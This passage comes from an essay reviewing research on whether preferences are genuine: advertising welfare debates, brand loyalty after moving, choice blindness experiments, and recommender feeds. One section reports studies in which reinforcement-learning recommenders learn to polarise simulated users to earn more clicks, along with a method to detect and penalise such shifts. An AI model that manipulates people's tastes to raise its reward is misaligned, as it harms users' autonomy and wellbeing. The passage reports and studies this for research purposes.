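Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, made the deeper objection that people may value the advertising itself. Advertising might give a shampoo some prestige, making each of the first 1,000 bottles worth 10 cents more to the customers who were already buying it. That adds $100 and turns the $20 loss into an $80 gain. Dixit and Norman's method leaves out this gain because it values those bottles by the same tastes before and after the campaign. As Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997) recount in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Dixit and Norman agreed in their reply that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising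 itself or whether it only shifts their preferences about goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first view because they disliked the consequences of the second.

Neither side could settle this from sales figures, because a customer who enjoys the prestige and a customer who has been fooled both pay the extra 10 cents. The disclosure test could sometimes distinguish them. Someone who buys an expensive watch to impress her colleagues may know exactly how advertising made it impressive and still want it. But a customer who believes that an expensive shampoo repairs her hair would probably lose interest on learning that it doesn't. Even real prestige may not be worth what society spends on it if one person's watch impresses people only by making other watches look cheap.

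In a further comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, Carl Shapiro (1980) pointed out that Dixit and Norman's calculation also goes wrong when there is more than one customer. After a campaign, some people want the shampoo much more than others do, and the bottles may go to those who now want them most. That is a gain when judged by the new tastes, but the calculation leaves it out.

The result can depend on these assumptions. Alston and colleagues studied advertising for meat in Australia and counted its direct effect on consumers as well as its effect on prices. Goddard (1996), discussing *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, reports that their estimate of consumers' losses was more than ten times the estimate from Dixit and Norman's method, enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss. She also stresses that people on a fixed income can buy more of one thing only by buying less of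 another. A campaign that increases beef sales may therefore reduce lamb sales, and a study of beef alone would miss that.

### Shoppers who move to another region

Americans in different regions buy different brands of the same everyday goods. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used these differences to study how long brand preferences last after people move. They combined household purchase records with a survey of where people had lived before. Someone who has moved to a new region sees the same products, prices and advertisements as her neighbours, so if she still buys differently, the difference probably comes from her past.

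When people moved, about 60% of the gap in brand purchases between their old region and their new one closed immediately. The remaining gap took about twenty years to halve. If a coffee brand has 60% of the market where people grew up and 30% where they now live, they would on average buy it about 42% of the time just after moving and about 36% of the time two decades later. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that lasting preferences of this kind explain 40% of the regional differences in brands' market shares.

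This is close to a removal test, and the result for brand preferences is mixed. More than half of the regional difference in what people buy depends on their current surroundings. The rest persists for decades after they leave their old surroundings, but that doesn't show that the favoured brand is better. If the same woman had grown up in the other region, she would probably have been just as loyal to its leading brand. Her loyalty is evidence of where she comes from, much as a former member's longing for Walden Two would be.

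The study also cannot show how much of the loyalty came from advertising. A child who grows up with one brand of coffee in the kitchen also learns from her parents and from drinking it. Hayek would have expected this, since he thought other people's example was a much stronger influence than any producer.

### What pharmacists buy for a headache

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) asked whether people who know more about such products still pay extra for the famous name. They used purchases that more than 125,000 households recorded with barcode scanners between 2004 and 2011, and surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. The average shopper correctly named the active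 ingredients of headache remedies 59% of the time, compared with 89% for pharmacists.

National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache remedy purchases, but only 9% of pharmacists'. If everyone bought like a pharmacist, purchases of these brands would fall by about two-thirds.

Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers compared households with similar incomes that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same three months. Shoppers who could name all the active ingredients were still 19 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand than those who could name none. Free samples at work do not seem to explain the results, because occupation also had a sizeable effect among people who were not currently employed. General education does not seem to explain them either, since nurses knew far more about headache remedies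 than lawyers did, despite less schooling.

Chefs showed the same tendency with basic ingredients such as salt and sugar, buying the store brand 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2%. For most foods, people who know a lot about the product are nearly as willing as everyone else to pay for the brand. Some may be paying for a taste they can detect, and others may have grown up with the brand.

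The study works as a limited disclosure test. It shows what people choose when they know what is in the packet, but not how they came to prefer it. A chef who knows all about mustard, for example, may not know why she likes the brand her mother bought. Many preferences for branded painkillers would fail this test, while most preferences for branded food would apparently pass.

Telling shoppers the facts may not be enough to make them buy as pharmacists do. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which informing shoppers that the active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on what they bought. A shopper may read the label and not believe it, or may suspect that the cheaper tablet is worse in some way the label doesn't mention. If she keeps her preference after such a brief disclosure, that is weak evidence that she would keep it if she really understood.

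A painkiller can work better when the patient believes in it, which lends some support to Fisher and McGowan's view. A person who learns that the brands are identical might save $4 but have a worse headache. The researchers acknowledge that the information could then leave her worse off. Her preference would fail the disclosure test even though satisfying it did her good.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

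*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) measured how much television advertising changes what Americans buy, using 288 established brands of everyday goods. Comparing sales in months with many advertisements and months with few would be misleading, because companies advertise more when they expect to sell more. The researchers instead used the borders between television regions, where families on either side live in similar places and use similar shops but may see different numbers of advertisements for the same brand.

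The effects were small. The median brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%, was about 0.014, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Roughly two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and for more than 80% of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising earned back less than a dollar.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies can make people want whatever they produce, and they support Hayek's claim that no single producer determines what consumers want. They also suggest that many companies, like Vicary's clients, have paid for more persuasion than they got. If a soup maker cut its television advertising by half, most of its customers would apparently keep buying the soup, so their preference passes a small removal test.

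The border comparison tests the effect of slightly less advertising for a brand that people have known for years. The migration study suggests that brand preferences can take decades to fade, so a family may keep buying the soup because of what it learned long ago. The border comparison would not show that earlier influence, because families on both sides had it. It also could not detect a wish for new cars or whiter teeth that advertising had spread through the whole country. And if two soup makers' campaigns cancel each other out, each may gain almost nothing even though together they persuade people to eat more soup.

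A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose a campaign raises monthly sales of spirits by 1%, from 1,000 bottles to 1,010. The extra ten bottles might have gone to ten people who would each have bought one sooner or later, or all ten might have gone to one recovering alcoholic. The campaign did far more harm in the second case, and the buyer may have wanted very much not to want the drink. Television companies show the same advertisement to everyone in a region, so they cannot single out that person. A feed that learns from each user's behaviour might be able to, so small average effects from television advertising offer little reassurance about such feeds.

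## Experiments on how well people report what they want

In experiments, psychologists have changed what people say they want with much less effort than advertisers, who spend heavily to change what people want and often fail. These experiments help show how reliable stated preferences are as evidence before anyone tries hard to distort them.

### Digits that changed what people would pay

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students at the start of a market research course. The products included a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates, and cost about $70 on average in shops. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, so $25 for a number ending in 25. The students then named the most they would pay. They had a reason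 to answer honestly, because a random draw could make either answer binding.

The students knew that the digits had nothing to do with the products, but those with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For each of the six products, students with digits above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. They seemed to know which wine they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

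Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she will offer more than $25 for the better one, to be consistent. An economist who saw only her offers would think she had known from the start how much each wine was worth to her.

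In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to an unpleasant tone for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. When they later named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. They all knew exactly what the tone was like, so unfamiliarity with a product can't fully explain why the first price affects people's answers.

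Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the same kind of manipulation had very little effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none on how they valued lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the tone and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The original keyboard comparison used groups of about eleven students, so the threefold gap was a rough estimate. Irrelevant numbers can probably change the prices people state, but not usually by that much.

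### Defending choices they had not made

In 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. Otherwise they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The Swedish group called this choice blindness.

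Faces are easy to confuse, and little depends on which one a person picks, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people saw general principles, and others saw current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed with forbidding the surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it.

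Participants corrected 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those on current issues, counting people who mentioned a problem only afterwards. In all, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the participants' original answers. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

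In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran a bolder version during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They asked people how they intended to vote and what they thought of 12 issues, such as petrol tax, that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly replaced the completed form with one that favoured the other side. These people corrected only 22% of the false answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up their answers, showed them which coalition they seemed to favour, and asked again how they would vote.

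The deceived participants' voting intentions moved an average of 16 millimetres along a 100-millimetre line, towards the coalition favoured by the false form. In a control group of 47 people with unaltered forms, the average was less than 2 millimetres. About 10% of the deceived participants switched firmly from one side to the other, and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. Hall and colleagues say that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

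The participants gave their new voting intentions to the person who had just added up their scores, so some may have wanted to seem consistent, much as the care-home residents wanted to please their director. The result also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In an Argentine version with 56 people, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants detected 40% of the altered answers, and nobody who initially supported a presidential candidate changed their voting intention.

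### Whether people noticed and kept quiet

In the choice blindness experiments, a swap counted as undetected if the person didn't mention it. Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice and say nothing. They showed each of 41 people pairs of colour photographs, asked which was more beautiful, and swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants mentioned about 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned, and very rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures even when they said nothing, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

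Many participants had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, so some blindness may be real when the options are hard to remember. Participants who recognised a swap after hearing about the trick also may not have noticed it at the time. But someone who can still say which picture she chose knows which one she preferred, even if she politely defended the other.

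The same doubt applies to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which tests for choice blindness in the kind of approval ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and clicked on the one they thought was better. On some trials, the next screen showed only the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they had to justify it. They failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. But nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and some of the justifications fitted the answer the person had actually chosen better than the one on the screen.

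A real rating platform would store the click that people made before a swap. Wu therefore seems wrong to argue that the training data end up corrupted whether people miss a swap or merely keep quiet, and so the distinction makes no difference to developers. More worryingly, the participants' clicks agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

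### Whether the answers stay changed

Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's tends to go down. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would shift this way even if nobody's tastes changed.

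Suppose Maria likes a red mug slightly better than a blue one, 6.5 against 5.5 on a ten-point scale, but she misjudges a little and rates both a 6. Because the mugs look equal, the experimenter offers her a choice between them, and she takes the red one, which she did like better. When she rates the mugs again, her errors will probably be different, so the best guess for her new ratings is 6.5 and 5.5. Her preference for the red mug seems to have grown by a point, although her tastes haven't changed. Chen and Risen proved that noisy ratings produce this pattern under general conditions. They also had some people choose only after the second rating, and the gap still appeared, even though the choice could not have caused it.

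Choice blindness experiments are less open to this criticism. A person who picked one face probably did like it better, so we would expect her to favour it again later even if her choices are noisy. If she instead comes to favour the face she was falsely told she had chosen, the false feedback is a more likely cause than noise.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested how long such changes last. They asked 140 people to rate political statements on a tablet and then go over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the answers, chosen at random, to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, but corrected only about half of the false ones. Some only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to explain it. A week later, both groups'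 opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among those who had explained their answers. They found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

Politeness is unlikely to explain a change that lasts a week. The participants who argued for the false answer may have found some of their own arguments convincing, so the change partly passes the reasons test. But they looked for arguments on only one side because they were mistaken about what they had said earlier. They learned about the trick only after the final questionnaire, so nobody knows whether their new opinions would have passed the disclosure test.

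The effect may depend on whether people can find new reasons for their preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied preferences between faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and the change they found had disappeared after a week, according to Strandberg and colleagues. People can discover many more new reasons for or against a school reform than for preferring one stranger's face to another.

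### Instructions, priorities and actual choices

Two studies from 2026 compared what people said with what they chose when nobody was trying to deceive them. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's earlier choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their written instructions did. An AI agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65% of choices correctly, because some lotteries are better than others by almost anyone's standards. Giving it thirteen of the person's earlier choices raised its accuracy by nine percentage points, while giving it the person's instructions raised it by six.

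The instructions worked worst for people whose choices departed from the standard economic theory of risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair only divides each chance of winning by four, so under the theory a person who takes the guaranteed prize should also take the 25% chance. Among people who never showed such patterns, the instructions predicted about as well as the choices. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the choices by 2.6. Someone who likes certainty but will gamble when nothing is certain may have a stable preference that is hard to describe in a few sentences.

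Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. These people then talked to chatbots and rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. If their stated priorities were good evidence of what they wanted, safety should have raised the ratings more among people who said they cared more about it.

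Whether people favoured chatbots with the qualities they had called important depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. One method used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, or of figures and names for factuality. By this measure, people's priorities had almost no connection with their ratings, with an average effect of 0.08 rating points. The other method used other participants' judgments of which chatbots were safe or factual. By this measure, people did favour chatbots with the qualities they had called important, with an average effect of 0.93 points. An analyst who used only the first method might have wrongly concluded that people don't know what they want, because counting cautionary phrases is a bad way to measure safety.

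But people also rewarded length, which the survey had not mentioned. Answers one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher. People's general priorities predicted little about who liked longer answers, but their specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. If a system will change the length of its answers, it is therefore better to ask people about length directly.

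None of this helped much in predicting which answer a particular person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and the most useful personal information raised it by only 0.13 percentage points.

### Built on the spot or reported with noise

These results could mean that people have a settled preference and report it with some error, or that they form the preference when asked, using whatever comes to mind. Wu favours the second view and cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and attributed their choice to differences in quality that did not exist.

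Inconsistent answers alone don't show that people are making up their preferences. Chen and colleagues used half of each person's conversations to estimate how much that person cared about length and other features, then did the same with the other half. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. But the correlations were nearly as low when the researchers simulated people with stable differences in taste and the same number of conversations, because six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste for length. A separate analysis of the whole group found that people do differ in stable ways.

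A better test is to ask the same question in ways that should make no difference. If people report a settled preference with random error, the errors should cancel out, and the average answer should be the same whichever irrelevant number they saw first. If the question helps to create the preference, the averages should differ however many people answer. The social security experiment supports the view that people construct the prices they are willing to pay when asked, though the weaker replications make the case less strong. It doesn't support the same view of rankings, because nearly everyone put the better wine first whatever their digits were.

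The digits might also have distorted the students' answers without changing what they wanted. The researchers could have tested this by offering the students a keyboard a month later without mentioning any number. If those with high digits still paid more, the digits had changed their preference; otherwise, they had changed only the answer. The political experiment with a one-week delay came close to this test, and its result is the best evidence here that questioning can produce a lasting preference. People could still pick out the right photographs after defending the wrong ones, and the Argentine voters kept their candidate, which is evidence that those preferences existed before anyone asked. People probably have settled preferences about some things and construct others when asked, more often about prices and unfamiliar policies than about votes or simple rankings.

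The formula for value learning describes a person by a fixed set of weights, w, and allows for errors in their choices. If the errors are random, more data will bring a machine's estimate closer to w. But if people construct their preferences when asked, w depends on the question. Suppose people would pay $10 on average for a box of chocolates after seeing a low number and $20 after seeing a high one. A machine that learns from equal numbers of both kinds of answer will estimate $15, and one that learns from three answers given after a high number for every one given after a low number will estimate $17.50. More data will make either estimate more precise, but neither is more accurate, because there is no true price.

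The machine could still learn the preferences that stay the same when the question changes. If people prefer the better wine whichever number they see first, a shop can safely stock that wine, but it will need another basis for setting the price.

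## Recommender systems that can change their users' tastes

A recommender system, the software that picks what each user of a website or app sees, records each person's reactions and adjusts what it shows them next. A television company, by contrast, learns almost nothing about how any one viewer reacts to an advertisement. Makers of recommender systems usually treat users' reactions as evidence of their tastes, but if what the system shows changes those tastes, the reactions are partly evidence of the system's own effects.

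### How a feed is ranked

Social media feeds used to be chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts a user followed at the top. Platforms now typically rank posts by expected engagement. Engagement is anything a user visibly does with a post, such as clicking on it, replying or watching a video. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one. It combines the predictions into a score for each post, shows the highest-scoring posts first and records what the user does. Engineers then retrain the prediction model on these records, and the cycle repeats.

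*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A platform has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. An infuriating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45, so it ranks higher in the feed, even if every reply would be angry.

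A recommender system records reactions only to the posts it has shown. If someone might love sailing videos but has never seen one, the records won't show it. After a few months, the records describe a person who has been reading this particular feed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that it is then hard to know why the system's predictions have improved. The system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

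### Better predictions or more predictable people

Nadia clicks on 40% of the gardening posts in her feed and 20% of the political ones. But if she read ten political posts, she would become so worried about politics that she would click on 60% of them from then on. Of the next thirty posts, she would click on 12 if they were all about gardening and 14 if they were all about politics (2 of the first ten and 12 of the other twenty).

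A system that picks whichever post is most likely to get the next click will show Nadia gardening. A system designed to get the most clicks over all thirty posts will do better with politics. Engineers can build the second kind with reinforcement learning, in which software finds by trial and error the strategy that earns the most reward over time. The system only has to find that people with records like hers click more in the long run if they see political posts early on. It doesn't need instructions to worry Nadia, or any concept of worry.

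The political posts might also have been good for Nadia. Perhaps she learned that the council was about to close her library, and was glad to know. Her clicks would rise from 20% to 60% either way, so we cannot tell from them whether the system found an interest she already had or made her anxious.

A system can also gain by making people more predictable. If someone likes cooking and football videos equally, the system will often guess wrong about which she wants tonight. Its guesses improve if it gradually replaces football with cooking until she loses interest in football. Short-sighted systems can have this effect too, by showing a little more of whatever got the last click.

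### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Many sites show users a prediction of how much they will like something and later ask them to rate it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested whether the prediction affects the rating. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a television comedy they had not seen. The experimenters told some of them beforehand that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and told others 1.5 stars. Both predictions were made up. The first group gave the episode an average of 3.48 stars, and the second gave it 2.78. When the experimenters described the system as being in an early stage of development, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star, a difference that could have been due to chance.

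In a later experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions from a real recommender system, many of which the researchers had secretly raised or lowered. Each star added to or taken from a prediction moved the person's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

When a recommender shows users a wrong predicted rating, their own ratings can shift toward it, which hides part of the error. If someone would have given a joke 3 stars but the system shows her a prediction of 4, she may give it 3.35. The error then looks like 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the system uses the inflated rating in its next prediction for her.

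The predictions probably changed what people reported more than what they enjoyed. In the television experiment, the effect was about as large when people saw the prediction only after watching the episode, too late to affect their enjoyment. The ratings were therefore poor evidence in the same way as the answers care-home residents gave their concert-loving director. The researchers could have tested whether the audience had come to like the comedy more by observing who chose to watch a second episode.

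### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers then asked whether a recommender system would learn to change people's tastes if doing so increased its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect her later clicks, which produce the system's reward. Where this chain exists, a system rewarded over time could learn to exploit it. Kasirzadeh and Evans count a system as exploiting it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect opinions.

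Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether this would happen by letting a standard learning algorithm make thirty recommendations at a time to five kinds of simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. At the start, the "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on research on polarisation, they also included a backlash effect, in which articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles.

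With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify which side they were on. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. A much simpler strategy, which tried sources at random for a while and then kept to the most popular one, earned a similar number of clicks. Whenever the researchers retrained the system, it learned to polarise people again, even though doing so earned few extra clicks.

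This experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a manipulative strategy without anyone suggesting it. The researchers wrote the backlash into the simulation, so we can't tell from this result whether such a strategy exists for real people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect such changes before a company releases a system. They train a model on what past users saw and chose, and use it to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new system. They then measure the system's influence by valuing everything users chose in two ways:

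influence = value by the tastes users have now − value by the tastes they would have had

Suppose someone has come to love quiz shows, and each one is worth 8 points to her but would have been worth 1 point without the system's influence. Each quiz show she watches then adds 7 points. A change in her tastes adds nothing if it doesn't affect how much she values what she watches.

It is hard to know what tastes people would have had without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues use two stand-ins: the tastes people started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items. They tested the method on simulated users who tended to adopt tastes that were convenient given what the system showed them. Users with some tastes also chose more predictably than others, which created an incentive for a system to push people towards those tastes. The table shows the total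 value of what users chose under three systems. The penalised system's reward also included how much users would have valued its recommendations under each of the two stand-in sets of tastes.

| Value of users' choices, judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Penalised long-term system |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tastes they had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| the tastes they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
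| the tastes they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest on engagement, the usual standard, as the first row shows. But judged by users' original tastes, the choices it led them to make had no value. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised system's engagement as slightly lower, but it was about 30% lower, which most companies would consider more than a slight drop. The penalised system's high scores in the other two rows are also less impressive than they look, because it was trained to do well on those measures.

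A company would not know its users' true tastes and would have to rely on the model's estimates. In the simulation, the estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-term systems correctly but overstated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. Such overestimates are dangerous because the unpenalised system is the one that most needs checking.

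Ashton and Franklin object to using a random feed as the standard. Someone who wants to learn to like opera may want a feed that changes her taste, and penalizing the system for departing from random recommendations would make it less able to help her. They would rather the system ask people which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues admit that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they intend it to err on the side of caution.

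### What people click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted to see. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

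Participants liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and after reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

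A defender of the ranking could argue that clicks are better evidence of what people want than survey answers, which show what people like to say they want. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants less political shouting and then spend the evening reading it. Ticking a box takes her almost no effort, but reading takes up time she values. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also gives this argument a little support, since people's choices predicted their later choices slightly better than their instructions did.

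But the answers in the Twitter study do not look like attempts to seem virtuous. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's feed by which tweets they said they wanted, it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much as before towards the other side. People trying to impress a researcher by seeming civil would have rejected hostility towards either side. Milli and colleagues also asked about particular tweets, and Chen and colleagues found that specific requests are better evidence of what people want from a chatbot than general priorities are.

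Engagement also includes behaviour that nobody would describe as choosing. A user who spends ten minutes arguing under an infuriating post may wish she had never seen it, but the ranking system counts the argument as a success. Ranking by engagement also doesn't always hold attention better than a chronological feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates users and the accounts they retweet, and in its model a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months.

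People could also show what they want by choosing a feed. When researchers surveyed X users in 2023, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of the 76% may never have considered the alternative.

Ranking by survey answers would also have drawbacks. The re-ranked feeds were less angry and partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been polite tweets from opponents. When a person rated tweets equally and they broke the tie in favor of tweets that weren't hostile, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Survey answers and clicks are both evidence of what a user wants, but they don't settle what is good for her. For example, she might say she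 doesn't want to see upsetting news about a war and still be better off knowing it.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

The Twitter study measured people's reactions right after they read each tweet. To find out whether a feed has lasting effects, researchers have to change the feed and wait. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, in cooperation with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some consenting users and measured their attitudes for up to three months.

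The change greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It also showed them more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Two related experiments on Facebook also left people's political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* One showed people less from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts.

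These findings are reassuring if an algorithm's influence lasts only as long as people use it. If it persists, switching off the algorithm would not reveal whether it had changed people's opinions years before. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could examine both possibilities because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

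Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% against 20%), and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

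Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among the 3,759 people who had been using it, those who changed to the chronological feed differed from those who kept the algorithm by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which could easily be chance. This group was three times as large, so a reversal of the same size would very probably have shown up.

The opinions of people who gave up the algorithm seem to pass the removal test, but the test is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The people who gave it up may have held opinions that it had shaped long before, or opinions that it had never affected. Those who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it deliberately, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found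 the asymmetry, but acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

Switching off the algorithm does not remove all of its influence. About 12% of participants who switched it on followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from accounts that participants began following while using the algorithm also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they would have without the weeks on the algorithm, though this figure comes from a small part of the sample.

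A user may change her mind about immigration because an activist she now follows made a good argument. Her new opinion would then do fairly well on the reasons test, although she may have heard mostly one side. X's algorithm favoured posts that got strong reactions, which were not necessarily the posts with the best evidence. It also showed posts from news organisations less than half as often as the chronological feed did.

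The tilt towards conservative content may not have been deliberate. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before, but *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that Twitter staff and outside academics ran on about two million users. The algorithm was already boosting right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

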